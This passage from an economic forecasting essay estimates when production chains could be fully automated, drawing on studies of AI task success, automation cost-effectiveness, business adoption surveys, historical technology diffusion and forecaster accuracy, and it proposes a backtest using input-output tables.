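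Uncertainty about the stages pushes the likely end date later still. Suppose a chain has 20 stages and each has a 90 percent chance of running without people by 2050. If the stages succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 12 percent. If a single breakthrough would automate all of them, the chance is 90 percent. The true chance is probably in between, since the same AI models and robots would work at many stages. A forecaster who uses the median date for a typical stage as the date for the whole chain will still usually be too early.

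### What machines can do

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) give the best current measure for desk work. They had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text, and asked people experienced in the work to grade the results. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030.

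A tenfold increase in task length lowered the models' success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve at most text tasks together, instead of going suddenly from failure to success on one group after another.

Even at a success rate of 97 percent, someone still has to find the 3 percent of failures. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, cutting failures from 30 percent to 1 percent would take 11 to 14 years, ending between 2036 and 2039. People make mistakes too, so firms might not wait that long. Mertens and colleagues call their projection a fast scenario because progress could slow, but progress has recently sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making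 progress about twice as fast as in the past. At twice the speed, failures would fall to 1 percent in the early 2030s.

Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, and there seems to be no comparable series for robots. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that current robots can do most physical tasks, at least in limited settings, but are seldom cheaper than people. A forecaster can estimate with some confidence when a chain's desk work will be automated, but most of the uncertainty about when the whole chain will be automated will come from physical work such as shearing, sewing and machine repair.

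### What is worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to estimate how much of the work exposed to AI would be profitable for firms to automate. It covers 414 tasks that computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images, might do. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

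At the prices of the time, firms acting alone would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for 23 percent of the pay for vision work. Even with free data and computing, the share was only 49 percent, because most firms have too little of any one task to justify the engineering. If a single system could do each task for the whole economy, the share was 88 percent.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that if the cost of a system fell by half every year, firms would find it worthwhile to automate half of vision work by 2026. If it fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be less than half in 2042. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share to grow linearly, because each further increase comes from work done in smaller firms or by lower-paid workers.

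These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They assume that a firm must train a system for each task. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would replace specialized ones or that any vendor could win more than a fraction of the market. Firms now rent the same general models for thousands of tasks. Where those models need no special training, the economy-wide figure is probably the better guide.

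A follow-up by members of the same team makes scale matter even more. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found that 11 percent of the pay for vision work was worth automating firm by firm, 96.7 percent if all the firms in a narrow industry shared a system, and 99.6 percent if the whole economy did. (The 11 percent doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024, because the two models calculate costs differently.)

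Accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches perfection, so firms often do best by automating most of a task rather than all of it. When an industry shares a system that automates only part of a task, the system does 93 percent of that task on average. Airport security screeners sort images into a few categories, and nearly all of their vision work is worth automating. Zoologists may have to tell 250 kinds of animal apart, and less than half of their vision work is worth automating.

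In the dated formula, partial automation can cut a stage's labor by more than 90 percent, after which the labor stays at that level until costs fall further. If every stage of making a coat that takes twenty hours of labor were cut by the 99.6 percent that Li and colleagues estimate for vision tasks, about five minutes of human work would remain. But vision tasks are a small part of the economy, and even the economy-wide system would replace work that earns less than 4 percent of all American pay.

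Forecasters also need to know what it costs a firm to connect AI to its own systems, which is hard to observe. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), treats this as a fixed cost separate from the price of running a model. Computing power has become much cheaper, but that saves little for a firm whose main expense is reorganizing its records.

### How many firms have switched

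The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the figure at once, so the two series can't be joined. The share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, it had reached 40.7 percent (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

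New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Fitting the simplest such curve, the logistic, to the two Census figures gives adoption by half of businesses by the end of 2028, 90 percent by 2033 and 99 percent by 2038. These dates are uncertain because the fit uses only two points. On any logistic curve, however, going from 90 to 99 percent takes slightly longer than going from 50 to 90, and the curve never reaches 100. Since full automation of a chain depends on the last firms, a forecaster has to decide how small a remainder to treat as zero.

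A firm can also use AI without handing much work over to it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, probably because the questions and the mix of firms differ. Yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Similarly, when the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected employment over the previous six months, 95.7 percent of businesses reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

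The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. At that rate, the labor in a unit of output would take about 150 years to halve. They were probably too cautious, since they answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, but their answers show that the adoption figures capture little of the formula's third share. Soto and colleagues, who compared data on AI's abilities, investment, adoption and jobs, concluded in July 2026 that the economy was in "a buildout phase" and that broad displacement had not yet begun.

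### How long earlier technologies took

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the best-known account of a slow switch to a new technology. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

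In factories built for steam, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because builders could then put up lighter, single-story factories and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Those gains required new buildings, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still worked.

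Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured lags more widely in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships but less than ten years for the internet, and newer technologies generally spread faster. However, these lags end when a country starts to use a technology, not when it finishes switching. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they start but falling further behind in how intensively they use what they adopt. This matters for a coat sewn in a low-wage country, where a machine also saves less in wages.

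Desk work should switch faster than factories did, because a firm can start using a language model without rebuilding anything. A quarter of American businesses were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power some 17 years after the first power stations. Physical stages look more like David's factories, since robots may work best in buildings designed for them. They also look more like the cotton and telephone cases, in which machines took roughly half a century or longer to take over half the work.

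The effect of faster AI progress depends on the relative length of these delays. Suppose the 25 years for materials in the example consist of 5 years until robots can do the work cheaply and 20 years for mines and mills to install them. If AI research went twice as fast, full automation would come in year 22 or 23. If installation took half as long instead, full automation would come in year 15.

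### How good recent AI forecasts have been

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd calculates that allowing 6 to 18 months for whatever they promised in 6 would have produced good forecasts.

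Todd predicted faster AI progress than most, but his forecasts were still too slow. He expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

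Some forecasts were closer. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The large misses were underestimates, with the median 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and nearly 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use.

Forecasts of economic effects have held up better than forecasts of capabilities. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, a little more than the 4 percent most had predicted. This is a reason for a chain forecast to set capability dates earlier than the consensus without making the same correction to adoption. However, the evidence covers only 18 months and mostly concerns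 software, mathematics and revenue, so it is weak evidence about robots.

Longer forecasts vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The experts' median date, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

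The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the event doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the event doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s. However, the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look slow. In April and May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of one Anthropic model.

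Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. The project's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

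The 2027 and 2050 dates describe different events, and neither is the date when a coat can be made without people. AI could surpass AI researchers long before it surpasses the best lawyers. The panel's milestone leaves out shearing, but it is also stricter than some chains require, since making a coat doesn't require AI that outperforms nearly every historian.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, covers the step from what AI can do to how much it is used. Even if rapid progress led AI to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts predicted that the share of American adults in the labor force would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or some 10 million lost jobs. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable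 AI would do to the economy, which corresponds mostly to the second and third shares in the dated formula.

### The test nobody has run

No study seems to have checked whether tracing exposure through a chain improves forecasts of the labor in a product. Researchers could do so with data that already exist. They would start from a world input-output table for 1995, calculate the hours embodied in each product per dollar of output, and predict the same figure for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They could compare four methods:

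- Assume that the hours in every product keep falling at their recent rate.
- Reduce the hours in a product according to the exposure of the industry that finishes it.
- Reduce the hours at every stage according to that stage's exposure, and add up what is left.
- Do the same, but allow for wages, the cost of machines and past rates of adoption.

The actual 2019 table, adjusted for inflation, would show which method came closest. If the third method did no better than the second, tracing would add nothing to the forecast. If neither beat the first, exposure scores would add nothing either, and it would be hard to improve on the Hunts' suggestion of extending past trends.

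The main risk is hindsight, because a language model asked today to rate the tasks of 1995 was trained on text about what has happened since. Patents carry dates, so researchers could reduce this risk by basing the scores on patents granted before 1995. They would also need to convert the scores into shares of hours, and could estimate that relationship for some countries and test it on others. Price indexes are another weak point, especially for products such as computers, whose quality has changed so much that hours per inflation-adjusted dollar mean little.

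Several studies have done part of this. Schmidt and colleagues tested patent-based measures of exposure against a century and a half of employment data, but they compared occupations and did not follow the chain. Svanberg and colleagues compared their scores with workers' risk of unemployment from 2010 to 2020. The scores explained 10.9 percent of the variation in that risk, while the best earlier measure explained 10.7 percent and most others less than 3 percent. But their study also compared occupations, and it used costs from the early 2020s to explain unemployment risk in the previous decade.

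Garg and colleagues tested their exposure ratings on held-out data by predicting the technology of each country's firms with a model fitted to the other countries. The ratings' success shows that they carry over to other countries, but not that they carry over to later years.

Among input-output studies, Anne Carter's *Structural Change in the American Economy* (1970) comes closest to dating the automation of a chain. It calculates how much labor the same final demand would have required with the technologies of several years between 1939 and 1961. A forecaster would have to predict this quantity, but Carter measured the change after it had happened and had no exposure scores to test against it.
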